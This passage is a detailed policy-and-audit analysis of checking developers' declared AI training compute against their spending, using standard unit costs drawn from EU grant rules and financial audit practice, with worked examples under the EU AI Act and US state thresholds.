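# Standard unit costs as an audit method for verifying declared training compute

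## Declared training compute and standard unit costs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Some AI laws impose duties that depend on this total, which developers report themselves. Because computation costs money, the developer's accounts also contain evidence of the training. An auditor could multiply the declared compute by a standard unit cost (a price per unit fixed in advance from past data), add a fixed percentage for overheads, and compare the result with what the developer spent. No regulator appears to check compute this way, but the parts of the method are already used separately. Public funders use standard prices to simplify grant accounts, financial auditors compare recorded amounts with expected amounts, and researchers estimate what training runs cost.

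### What the developer declares

A model consists largely of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts step by step as the model processes data. The arithmetic this requires is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish the total number of operations from a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second and confusingly abbreviate as FLOP/s. A legal limit on FLOP applies to the total amount of computation, however fast the developer performs it.

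AI models are trained on accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that perform many operations at once. Each type of chip has a peak performance, the most operations per second it can theoretically perform in a given number format. An accelerator-hour is one chip occupied for one hour, which is roughly what a company pays for when it rents hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, which has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. At that rate, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, or 168 accelerator-hours. Performing 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would occupy about 5,300 such chips for ten weeks.

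A training run takes more accelerator-hours than the chips' peak performance implies, because no real run keeps its chips at peak. Chips sit idle while data arrives, other chips finish their work, or engineers replace failed parts. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a run achieves. At a utilisation of 40% (a figure chosen only for illustration), an A100 performs about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a week, but the week's rent is the same as it would be at peak. Cost therefore tracks accelerator-hours quite closely and FLOP only indirectly.

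Lawmakers chose training compute because it gives some information about a model before anyone has tested it. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text, a pattern described by scaling laws. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces data on 231 language models in which the larger runs reach lower error. A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test its capabilities. Finally, a high threshold spares small companies, since compute on that scale is expensive.

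Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and perhaps a worsening one. Every year, better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. Techniques that developers apply after the main run, which Heim and Koessler call post-training enhancements, can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. Erben and colleagues add that newer systems gain some of their ability from computation at the time of use, which a count of training operations does not include. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to bring models to a regulator's attention, and that closer tests should determine what the developer must then do.

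Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The presumption does not apply to a model just below the threshold, so a developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could escape it by declaring 9 × 10^24, an understatement of 18%. A developer would gain nothing from the law by overstating its compute.

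Heim and Koessler list resistance to circumvention among the merits of compute because a developer who trains with less of it generally gets a weaker model. This is a good argument about using less compute, but it doesn't address a developer who uses the full amount and reports less.

A developer can also declare a low figure without lying. Erben and colleagues note that no standardised method exists for measuring training compute across different kinds of model, and what to count is open to argument. They would include by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because so many companies repeat the later stages so often that re-measuring is impractical. Two honest developers with identical runs could therefore declare different totals, and a developer near the threshold has a reason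 to prefer the smaller one.

Erben and colleagues divide verification into checking the amounts that developers declare and finding runs that they never declared. For declared amounts, they propose comparing two estimates of the same run, one based on hardware (chips, time, peak performance and utilisation) and one based on the model's size and training data. The comparison's weakness is that the developer will usually supply the inputs to both estimates. They also suggest using cloud companies' records, though they doubt that regulators have the legal power to obtain them. Spending is an attractive further source of evidence because others, such as suppliers, lenders, tax authorities and financial auditors, already have their own reasons to examine it.

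### Paying by the unit: EU grants

Public funders commonly use standard unit costs. The model here is the EU's Common Provisions Regulation, Regulation 2021/1060, which governs several large funds for regional development, employment and related purposes. Ordinarily, a grant recipient collects invoices and payslips, and the authority reimburses the costs actually incurred. Article 53 also permits three simplified forms of reimbursement. A unit cost is an amount per unit, such as an hour of work. A lump sum is a single amount that covers a whole category of costs, or all of them. A flat rate covers one category of costs with a percentage of another.

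All three depend on someone having set the amount properly beforehand. Under Article 53, authorities can do this through a "fair, equitable and verifiable" calculation based on statistics, other objective information, expert judgement, the individual recipient's verified historical data or the recipient's usual accounting practices. They may instead use rates from comparable EU or national schemes, agree a draft budget in advance for projects of up to €200,000, or apply one of the percentages provided in the regulation. Some of those percentages need no justification, such as up to 7% of direct costs or up to 15% of direct staff costs for overheads. An authority that wants to use a rate of up to 25% of direct costs has to produce the calculation.

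Staff time is the simplest example. Under Article 55, an authority may divide a full-time employee's latest documented annual employment cost by 1,720 hours to get an hourly rate. If the annual cost is €51,600, the rate is €30, and 400 hours of work on the project cost €12,000. Article 56 allows a flat rate of up to 40% of staff costs to cover everything else, which adds up to €4,800, for a total of up to €16,800. The flat rate requires no receipts for items such as office rent or a printer. If a pay rise halfway through the project brings the employee's actual cost to €33 an hour, the total stays the same, because under Article 63 the eligible expenditure equals the calculated amount.

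The auditor then only has to check the 400 hours, by establishing whether this person existed and worked them on this project. Article 55 provides one crude safeguard: the hours declared for a person in a year may not exceed the number of hours used to calculate the rate.

This system has a good record on its own terms. The European Court of Auditors (2024), the EU's external auditor, reviewed its checks on regional spending between 2017 and 2022. It found errors in about 4% of transactions that used simplified costs and about 20% of those that reimbursed actual costs. But an error here means a breach of the funding rules. A grant that pays €30 for an hour that actually cost €33 contains no error, so the 4% doesn't measure how closely standard prices match real ones. The error rate is lower partly because the price can no longer be counted as wrong. Projects that use simplified costs may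 also differ from the others in ways that make errors rarer.

The errors that do occur are most often in the design of the rate, and a badly designed rate affects every claim that uses it. The European Court of Auditors describes a Czech scheme with a flat rate of 25% for indirect costs. Recipients could declare equipment purchases as a direct cost and also include hypothetical depreciation of the same equipment in the base for the 25%. Every project under those national rules over-declared its costs. A standard price for compute risks the same mistake. The price of an accelerator-hour may already include hardware costs, which a careless uplift (the percentage added for unmeasured costs) would count twice.

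### Expecting an amount: financial audit

The method takes its price from grant costing and its comparison from financial audit, where the comparison is called a substantive analytical procedure. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, defines it as comparing an amount the company has recorded with the auditor's own expectation of that amount, to find out whether the record contains a misstatement. The External Reporting Board's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 520 Analytical Procedures* (2011), which conforms to the international standard ISA 520, gives payroll as an example. If a company has a known number of employees at fixed rates of pay, the auditor can multiply the two to predict the year's payroll with high accuracy, without checking individual payslips.

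The auditor first decides whether the relationship is predictable enough to use and whether the data behind it are reliable, and then forms the expectation. The next step is to set the tolerance, the largest difference the auditor will accept without further inquiry. ACCA's *Analytical procedures*, guidance from a professional body for accountants, recommends setting the tolerance before calculating the actual difference, since an auditor who has already seen the difference may be tempted to choose a tolerance that accommodates it. The auditor then compares the expectation with the declared figure. If the difference is too large, the auditor asks management for an explanation, looks for evidence that supports it, and carries out other tests if the explanation proves inadequate. Under ISA 520, the tolerance shrinks as the risk of misstatement grows, so a small tolerance would seem appropriate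 for a developer that declares a total just below a legal threshold.

How much such a comparison proves depends on its inputs. Under the External Reporting Board's standard, a prediction of rental income from the number of flats, the rents and the vacancy rate can be persuasive enough to replace detailed checks if the auditor has verified those elements. The American PCAOB's *AU Section 329 Substantive Analytical Procedures*, since renumbered AS 2305, adds that relationships are usually easier to predict in a stable environment than in a changing one. The price of computation is much less stable than payroll.

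The same American text warns that analytical procedures alone are "not well suited to detecting fraud", because managers can override a company's controls and adjust the records so that the expected relationships still appear to hold. Where the risk of a material misstatement is significant, these procedures will probably not provide enough evidence by themselves. A cost check on declared compute has the same limit, which matters more for compute than for most things. The check can expose carelessness, or a false declaration by a developer who did not adjust the accounts to match.

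### The inversion

Grant costing, payroll tests and the compute check all use the same equation, in which quantity times price equals the total amount of money. Any two of these terms determine the third, and the three practices differ in which term is in doubt.

| | Quantity | Price | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU grant with a unit cost | Hours worked, which the auditor checks | Fixed in advance | Follows from the other two |
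| Payroll test in an audit | Number of employees, already known | Rates of pay, already known | The recorded amount under test |
| Check on declared compute | The declared amount under test | Standard unit cost | Ledger cost, which the auditor must know independently |

In a grant audit that uses standard unit costs, the auditor takes the price as given and checks the number of units. With training compute, nobody outside the company has seen the number of units, and multiplying the declared number by a standard price does not verify it on its own. If a developer declares half its compute, the expected cost is also halved, and the auditor cannot tell from that figure alone that the declaration is false. The standard price becomes useful only when the auditor can compare the expected cost with the ledger cost, which is the amount recorded in the developer's own accounts.

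When auditing grants under a simplified cost scheme, the European Court of Auditors does not normally ask for actual costs. But when it needs to verify that a declared activity took place, it may look for evidence that someone actually incurred and paid costs. The compute check likewise uses spending as evidence of the declared units of compute.

The reversal also changes the effect of an inaccurate price. Suppose a declared total corresponds to 8 million accelerator-hours and the standard price is $2 an hour (both figures invented). The expected cost, before any uplift, is $16 million, but the ledger shows $24 million. The developer may have used 12 million hours at the standard price, or it may have used the declared 8 million and paid $3 for each, and the auditor cannot tell which from the comparison. In grants, the gap between the standard and the real price is harmless because the rules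 make the standard price the correct one. Here the whole gap becomes an error in the estimated quantity, so if the real price is 50% above the standard, the auditor will overestimate the hours by 50%. To catch the developer who declared 1.1 × 10^25 as 9 × 10^24, the auditor would have to distinguish an honest cost from one about 22% higher, which requires a more accurate price than grant authorities need.

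The other difficulty is independence, because a ledger that the developer can rewrite to fit the declaration is not evidence for it. Under both audit standards, data from outside the company deserve more trust. Under the PCAOB's standard, inside sources also deserve more trust when they are independent of the people responsible for the figure under audit. An invoice from a cloud company is therefore stronger evidence of compute than an internal spreadsheet by the team that calculated the FLOP.

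The standard price needs the same protection, and grant practice is a poor guide here. The Common Provisions Regulation allows a rate to come from the recipient's own verified historical data. Suppose a developer spent $40 million on a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and declared half of it. An auditor who divides the spending by the declared compute gets a price of $40 million per 10^25 FLOP, twice the true one. The next year the developer spends $60 million on 3 × 10^25 FLOP and again declares half. The auditor expects a cost of 1.5 times $40 million, or $60 million, which is exactly what the books show. Auditors call this kind of test circular. The PCAOB's page *Substantive Analytical Procedures* describes a June 2024 proposal to revise its standard, which would forbid auditors to base an expectation on the company's own amount or on information derived from it. The danger is smaller with staff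 hours, because "verified" means somebody has checked the hours as well as the wages. Past declarations of compute have mostly not been checked this way, so a standard price has to come from outside the developer, or from runs whose FLOP somebody else has counted.

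## What reporting laws require, and which have used a standard price

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on training compute. Its threshold has been 10^25 FLOP since the Act became law. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still shows that figure in the text as of 27 July 2026. Laws in California, New York and Illinois use 10^26 FLOP. None of these laws now requires anyone to price compute, although a vetoed Californian bill and the first version of New York's law both included a requirement that developers value it at average cloud prices.

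### When a developer must produce a figure

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider (roughly, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that companies plan and allocate computing resources before the main training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total by then and to notify it before the run starts if the estimate meets the threshold. The notification should give the amount to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider estimated it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

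A notified figure may therefore be a forecast. Before comparing it with the accounts, an auditor would have to check whether the run went as planned, because a developer that stopped early or trained for an extra month will have spent a different amount without misleading anyone.

A more serious problem is that a developer who puts its total at 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify the Commission. The guidelines tell such providers to keep monitoring their compute in case it passes the threshold later, but until then the Commission may receive no figure from the companies with the most to gain from understating it.

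Their figures should still exist in the technical documentation. Article 53, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires providers to keep this documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation includes information about computational resources and energy consumption. But providers of free and open-source models can be exempt unless the model has systemic risk, which passing the threshold normally implies. An openly released model with a claimed total just under 10^25 might therefore come with no documentation for the authorities.

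Article 91 also lets the Commission request the provider's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", according to the text given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. This seems broad enough to include invoices and ledger extracts, since a provider's duties depend on its compute total. But the request goes to the provider, so an auditor who relied on it would receive the cloud company's invoices from the developer whose declaration is in doubt.

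The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative, and the provider's additional duties then date from when the model met the condition. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

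### What the total includes

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the provider counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is that it used more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. To determine whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, the provider counts the cumulative total, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The documentation of a supposedly ordinary model may therefore give the smaller number, even though the larger one determines the model's legal status. An auditor has to establish which number the documentation gives before multiplying it by a unit cost.

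Besides the main training run, the cumulative total includes fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data) and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. When a developer merges existing models or starts from one that is already trained, the compute that went into the earlier models also counts. The declared total can then be large while the developer's ledger cost is small, because somebody else may have paid for the earlier training.

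Far more often the ledger will contain spending that the total leaves out. Under the guidelines, providers need not count evaluations that only diagnose the model, exploratory research that improves it only through what the researchers learn, or failed experiments in generating synthetic data if they discard the results. By the same reasoning, they presumably need not count an abandoned training run if its only result was what the engineers learned. The total also excludes auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. The developer has to pay for the chips used in all of this work.

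Another, more contentious exclusion covers distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Under the guidelines, the developer need not count the compute that trained the teacher, although generating non-public training data with it does count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, regard this kind of exclusion as a loophole. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. They say that DeepSeek made it partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model, and that the $6 million omits the cost of training R1. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting the compute that trained teacher models, but the final version exempts it.

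Casper and colleagues would generally count all compute the developer uses in developing the finished system, exempting open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Their total is closer to what a developer pays for, so it is easier to compare with a ledger.

| Computation | Commission guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main run and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted, except fine-tuning only to reduce societal risks |
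| Generating non-public training data, including discarded data | Counted | Counted |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Need not be counted | Counted, unless the teacher is an existing open model |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not be counted | Counted |
| Evaluations | Need not be counted if purely diagnostic | Counted, except those only to reduce societal risks |
| Exploratory research | Need not be counted if only people learn from it | A grey area, to be explained in a report |

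The repeated calculations in the table are less trivial than they look. Providers may estimate their compute by any method, and the guidelines describe two. The architecture-based estimate for a typical large language model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model processes in training. The guidelines apply it to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and get 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The 6 consists of about two operations per parameter and token in the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, and about four in the backward pass, when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters.

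The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Engineers often discard some of them and recalculate them when needed. If a developer recalculated everything, the chips would perform about eight operations per parameter and token, while the declared total would still count six. The run would then involve a third more arithmetic than declared, which the guidelines allow.

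The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they were in use, H their peak performance and U their utilisation. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 hours on A100 chips. With an assumed peak of 300 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which the guidelines round to 10^23. The product of N and L is the number of accelerator-hours, so a provider that chooses this method and documents it properly has already written down the quantity that costs money. A provider that chooses the architecture-based method has not, and the auditor has to infer the hours.

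Both methods count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips usually perform more operations per second in less precise number formats, so two developers with the same declared total can have quite different bills.

### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts a provider's estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported amount. It allows this margin because precise estimates can be difficult, particularly before training is complete. Providers must document their assumptions and uncertainties.

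The 30% margin is a share of the reported amount, so a report of R is consistent with a true total between 0.7R and 1.3R. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, so the developer in the earlier example, who used 1.1 × 10^25 and declared 9 × 10^24, is within the margin. For a report just below the threshold, the true total could be almost 1.3 × 10^25.

This does not make deliberate understatement lawful. A provider that knows its total is 1.1 × 10^25 knows it has passed the threshold, which triggers the duty to notify. But if its two estimates are 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25, and it reports the lower one as its best judgement, a breach would be hard to prove from the number alone. A gap of less than 30% between the declaration and another estimate is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, even before allowing for errors in the standard price, which may well be larger.

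An auditor may learn more from the documentation than from the total. For example, the auditor can ask why the provider assumed 35% utilisation when its engineers had measured 45%, because the 30% margin does not explain that choice.

### The American thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning or other material modifications by the developer. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, a figure that comes from ordinary financial accounts. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model, but the report doesn't have to include the compute total. In effect, a developer declares only whether a model exceeds the threshold, and an auditor would have to obtain the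 total separately.

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law use the same threshold. The federal government also adopted it briefly in 2025, in a rule on exporting the parameters of advanced models. Casper and colleagues note that the government has since rescinded that rule.

Illinois also provides for audits, due from 2028, but these may not verify the compute figure that makes a developer's safety duties apply. An auditor hired only to check whether the developer meets those duties could take the figure as given. If only developers above the threshold must be audited, a developer that falsely claims to be below it never has to hire an auditor, however broad the audit's scope. Someone other than the developer therefore has to be able to start a check on compute.

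### Cloud prices as a legal standard

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included a standard way of pricing compute. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated that cost using their reasonable assessment of average market prices for cloud compute at the start of training. For fine-tuning a covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, with the cost calculated in the same way.

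The original RAISE Act had a similar test but defined "compute cost" more carefully, as the cost of the compute used in the final training run at average published US cloud compute prices when training began, again as reasonably assessed by whoever trained the model. A frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, although a model distilled from a frontier model needed only a compute cost above $5 million. An amendment signed in March 2026 removed the $100 million test, but some law firms' notes still describe it as current.

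The dollar test limited how many developers the law would cover as compute became cheaper. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, an A100 performs about 4.5 × 10^17 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 220 million accelerator-hours. At any price above 45 cents an hour, the run costs more than $100 million, so the dollar test does not exempt it. If a chip four times as fast rented for a hypothetical $1 an hour, the same run would take about 56 million hours and cost $56 million. A developer using that chip would have to reach 1.8 × 10^26 operations before the law applied.

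A standard price also treats developers alike. If one company rents its chips at the full published rate, another gets a large discount from a cloud company that is also an investor, and a third owns its data centres, their ledgers would show three different costs for identical runs. A test based on actual spending might cover only the first company, but a test based on an average market price would give all three the same result. The same argument is made for unit costs in EU grants, and I think it is a good one for deciding whom a law covers.

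But neither text set a price. Under the EU's grant rules, an authority sets the rate in advance, whereas these provisions left the developer to assess it. An average of cloud prices could mean several things. Suppose a run takes 40 million accelerator-hours, and cloud companies charge $3 an hour on demand and $2 to customers who commit for a year (all invented figures). The run costs $120 million at the first rate and $80 million at the second, so whether the law applies depends on which rate is used. New York's reference to published prices would have excluded private discounts, but cloud companies also publish rates for long commitments.

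Neither provision could have exposed a false declaration, because the developer would have multiplied the market price by its own count of compute. The legislators wanted to know how large a run was, not whether the developer had reported it truthfully, so they did not need the ledger. The provisions are a precedent for pricing compute at a standard rate, but not for comparing the result with actual spending.

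### Cost and compute as separate tests

Casper and colleagues propose separate cost and compute thresholds, so that passing either one would trigger a law's requirements. Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, a model generally had to pass both, so developers could stay outside the law by keeping a model below either threshold.

Their main argument is that developers can trade computation against spending on data. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computation, while human-written data is expensive and takes none. A developer could therefore avoid a compute threshold by buying more human-written data, or avoid a cost threshold by generating more data by machine.

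They also argue that each measure can serve as a failsafe for the other in cases of error or fraud. A developer that pays to use another company's model has an invoice, even though it may not know how much computation its queries used. Casper and colleagues call such costs "unambiguous and auditable". This is the closest argument in the literature to the reasoning behind a cost check, and it is convincing for bought services.

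The case for using cost as a failsafe is less convincing for the main training run of a company that owns its chips. Casper and colleagues exclude buying hardware from their definition of development, along with human labour and operations. Taken literally, this would leave such a company with very little cost to report for its largest use of compute. A regulator could assign a market price to each accelerator-hour, but the cost would then depend on the reported hours, so it could no longer act as a failsafe for them.

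Erben and colleagues favour compute as the measure. They consider it the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release, and judge that other metrics do worse on the qualities a threshold needs. They also count its correlation with financial resources as an advantage. If a compute threshold already singles out the developers with the most money, a separate cost threshold adds less.

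Money is also a difficult legal measure because a dollar buys different amounts of computation depending on the contract, the chip and the year, whereas a FLOP is the same in every company. Legislators can remove those differences with a standard price, as California's tried to. A standard price works best for a threshold, but it hides what the developer actually paid, which an auditor needs to check the declaration. A regulator who wanted both would have to collect two cost figures for the same run.

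Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports. For each activity, such as data curation, the main run or fine-tuning, the developer would describe what it did, justify any estimates and exemptions, show its calculation, and state the resulting cost and compute. An auditor could then divide cost by compute for each item. If the main run cost three times as much per FLOP as fine-tuning on the same chips, the auditor could ask why. A single total for the whole project would hide that difference. The auditor could also exclude the experiments and evaluations that the EU's definition leaves out, provided that the developer had allocated the spending honestly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such reports would mean more work for developers and a greater risk of leaking sensitive information.

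Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate quantities that they cannot practically measure, and they suggest using the market value of compute to do so, which could defeat the check. A developer that spent $10 million on another company's model could divide the bill by a market price and report the result as compute. An auditor who multiplied that compute by a similar price would get close to $10 million, whatever computation had actually taken place. The itemised report would therefore need to identify every compute figure derived from a cost, and every cost derived from compute, so that the auditor could exclude them from the comparison.

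## Calculating the expected cost and the tolerance

An auditor needs only the hardware-based formula, a price and an uplift to convert a declared total into an expected cost. Deciding how far the ledger may differ from that cost is harder, because errors in the price, the utilisation and the overheads multiply.

### From FLOP to dollars

The formula is C = N × L × H × U (chips, seconds, peak performance and utilisation). Chips times seconds, divided by 3,600, gives accelerator-hours, so

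accelerator-hours = C / (3,600 × H × U).

The denominator is the number of operations that one chip performs in an hour. Multiplying by an hourly rate and adding the uplift gives

expected cost = C / (3,600 × H × U) × hourly rate × (1 + uplift).

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP on NVIDIA H100s. Each chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes about 7.02 million accelerator-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, these hours cost about $14.04 million, and a 25% uplift brings the expected cost to about $17.55 million. The rate, utilisation and uplift are illustrative, and an auditor would need evidence for each.

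The same equation also runs backwards, from money to compute:

implied compute = ledger cost / (hourly rate × (1 + uplift)) × 3,600 × H × U.

If the developer really used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it needed 14.0 million hours and its ledger shows $35.1 million. The auditor divides this by the hourly rate of $2.50, which includes the uplift, and multiplies the resulting hours by 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. This gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the declared figure. The result is exact only because the auditor assumed the developer's real price, utilisation and overheads.

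| Training compute | Accelerator-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | With a 25% uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 7.0 million | $14.0 million | $17.6 million |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 14.0 million | $28.1 million | $35.1 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70.2 million | $140 million | $176 million |

Even without an uplift, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million if the hourly price exceeds about $1.42. Above that price, SB 1047's dollar test would have made no difference to a developer using this chip in this way.

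A standard unit cost could also be a price per FLOP, which is simpler to apply but assumes a particular chip, number format and utilisation. The figures above, for example, amount to $14 million per 10^25 FLOP. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, a short note by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates that 10^26 FLOP costs about $69 million on H100s at $2 an hour and $119 million on the older A100s at $0.80 an hour. An auditor who applied the H100 price to a developer that used A100s would suspect it of having used 1.7 times its declared compute. A separate hourly price for each type of chip avoids this mistake, but the auditor has to find out which chips the developer used.

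When a training run uses several types of chip, the European Commission lets providers estimate compute from a weighted average of the chips' peak performance. This average is not enough to calculate the cost, because the chips also have different prices. The auditor should calculate the hours and the cost for each type of chip, and for each phase of training if the number format changes, and then add them up.

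Auditors also need to check which cost a percentage refers to. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the network between servers makes up 19% of a cluster's total hardware cost. To include the network, the paper therefore multiplies the cost of the servers alone by 100/(100 − 19), or about 1.23, which adds 23% rather than 19%.

### Who supplies the utilisation

If the auditor takes the utilisation from the declaration, a developer can understate its compute and still match its ledger. Suppose again that it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but it declares 10^25 FLOP at 20%. The auditor calculates 14.0 million hours and an expected cost of $35.1 million, the same amount as in the ledger. According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, so the false utilisation figure would be low but plausible.

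Auditors can use cost to check the declared GPU-hours, but not how much compute those hours produced. In one of the European Commission's examples, the developer of a small language model reported 370,000 hours on H100s, and the Commission assumed 50% utilisation to estimate 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At $2 an hour with a 25% uplift, those hours should cost $925,000, which an auditor could confirm from a ledger. But at 25% utilisation, the same hours would cost the same amount and yield half the compute.

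The auditor therefore needs a utilisation figure that doesn't come from the declaration. One source is the engineers' original logs, if the auditor can get them. Erben and colleagues describe utilisation as the number of tokens the system processes per second divided by the most it could process at the chips' peak, so a log of tokens and times is enough to calculate it for a known model. Without logs, the auditor has to assume a standard value. Across the usual range, the expected cost of 10^25 FLOP runs from $11.7 million at 60% utilisation to $35.1 million at 20%.

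### Number formats and repeated calculations

Using half as many bits per number typically doubles a chip's peak performance. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format, compared with 989 trillion in a 16-bit format. Since the EU counts all operations equally, a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can get twice the FLOP for the same rent.

If utilisation stays at 40% of the higher peak, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $8.8 million in 8-bit with the uplift, compared with $17.6 million in 16-bit. An auditor who wrongly assumed 16-bit arithmetic would therefore expect an honest developer to have spent twice as much as it did. A more serious problem is that a developer could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 8-bit for $17.6 million, declare a 16-bit run of 10^25 FLOP, and pass, because its spending would match the expected cost of the declared run. The number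 format also changes which runs a dollar threshold covers, since 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit costs more than $100 million only at prices above about $2.85 per chip-hour.

Developers often mix formats within a run, so Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak performance for the format used in each phase. They suggest assuming the smallest format when several processes with different formats share the same chips and can't be separated, though this may overestimate the compute. An auditor who doesn't know the format can also assume the smallest one when working back from the ledger, and treat the result as an upper limit.

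NVIDIA's datasheet gives the H100 a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but Clark points out that this includes a doubling for sparsity, a feature that speeds up the chip when half of a model's parameters are zero in a fixed pattern. Training generally doesn't use sparsity, so the relevant figure is half as large, or 1,979 trillion. The 16-bit peak with sparsity is 1,978 trillion, almost the same as the 8-bit peak without it. An auditor who sees a peak of about 1,980 trillion in a developer's documents therefore has to ask which of the two it is.

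Repeated calculations distort the comparison in the other direction. A developer that recalculates all its intermediate results performs about eight operations for every six it has to declare. Only three quarters of its work counts towards the declaration, so if its chips run at 40% of their peak, the utilisation for declared compute is 30%. A declared run of 10^25 FLOP then takes 9.4 million chip-hours and costs $23.4 million with the uplift. An auditor who assumed 40% would conclude that this honest developer had performed a third more compute than it declared.

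The remedy is to define C and U the same way. If the declaration excludes repeated calculations, the utilisation must exclude them too. A utilisation figure based on tokens per second excludes them automatically, because recalculating a result doesn't produce more tokens. A measurement of every operation the chip performs includes the repeated work, so the auditor has to correct for it.

### Testing a published price per FLOP

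Published conversions from FLOP to dollars may not be suitable as standard unit costs, because they depend on assumptions about price and scope. Heim and Koessler put the cost of training at $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. They assume $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they call "a rather optimistic assumption", and include only the final large training run. Their note on the calculation doesn't state the utilisation or the number format, but the reverse formula gives the combined effect of the two on throughput.

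At $1.80 an hour, $7 million buys 3.9 million accelerator-hours. The chips must average about 714 trillion operations per second each to perform 10^25 operations in that time. That is 72% of the H100's 16-bit peak, well above the 20% to 60% utilisation that Erben and colleagues report. Rounding does not explain the gap, because utilisation would still be 67% if the true cost were $7.5 million.

The same 714 trillion operations per second is only 36% of the 8-bit peak, which is an ordinary utilisation rate. Clark estimates that 10^25 FLOP would cost $6.94 million, and states that he assumes 8-bit arithmetic at about 2,000 trillion operations per second, 40% utilisation and $2 an hour. Heim and Koessler may have assumed something similar, although the agreement between the two results doesn't prove it. Clark then multiplies his estimate by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster problems, which raises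 it to $10.4 million.

Heim and Koessler used the conversion of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP to show that cost rises in proportion to compute, and its hidden assumptions hardly matter for that purpose. They do matter in an audit, because an auditor who took the figure as the standard could wrongly suspect an honest developer of under-declaring its compute. For example, a developer that trained in 16-bit, spent $17.6 million and truthfully declared 10^25 FLOP would seem to have used 2.5 × 10^25.

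### Combining the errors

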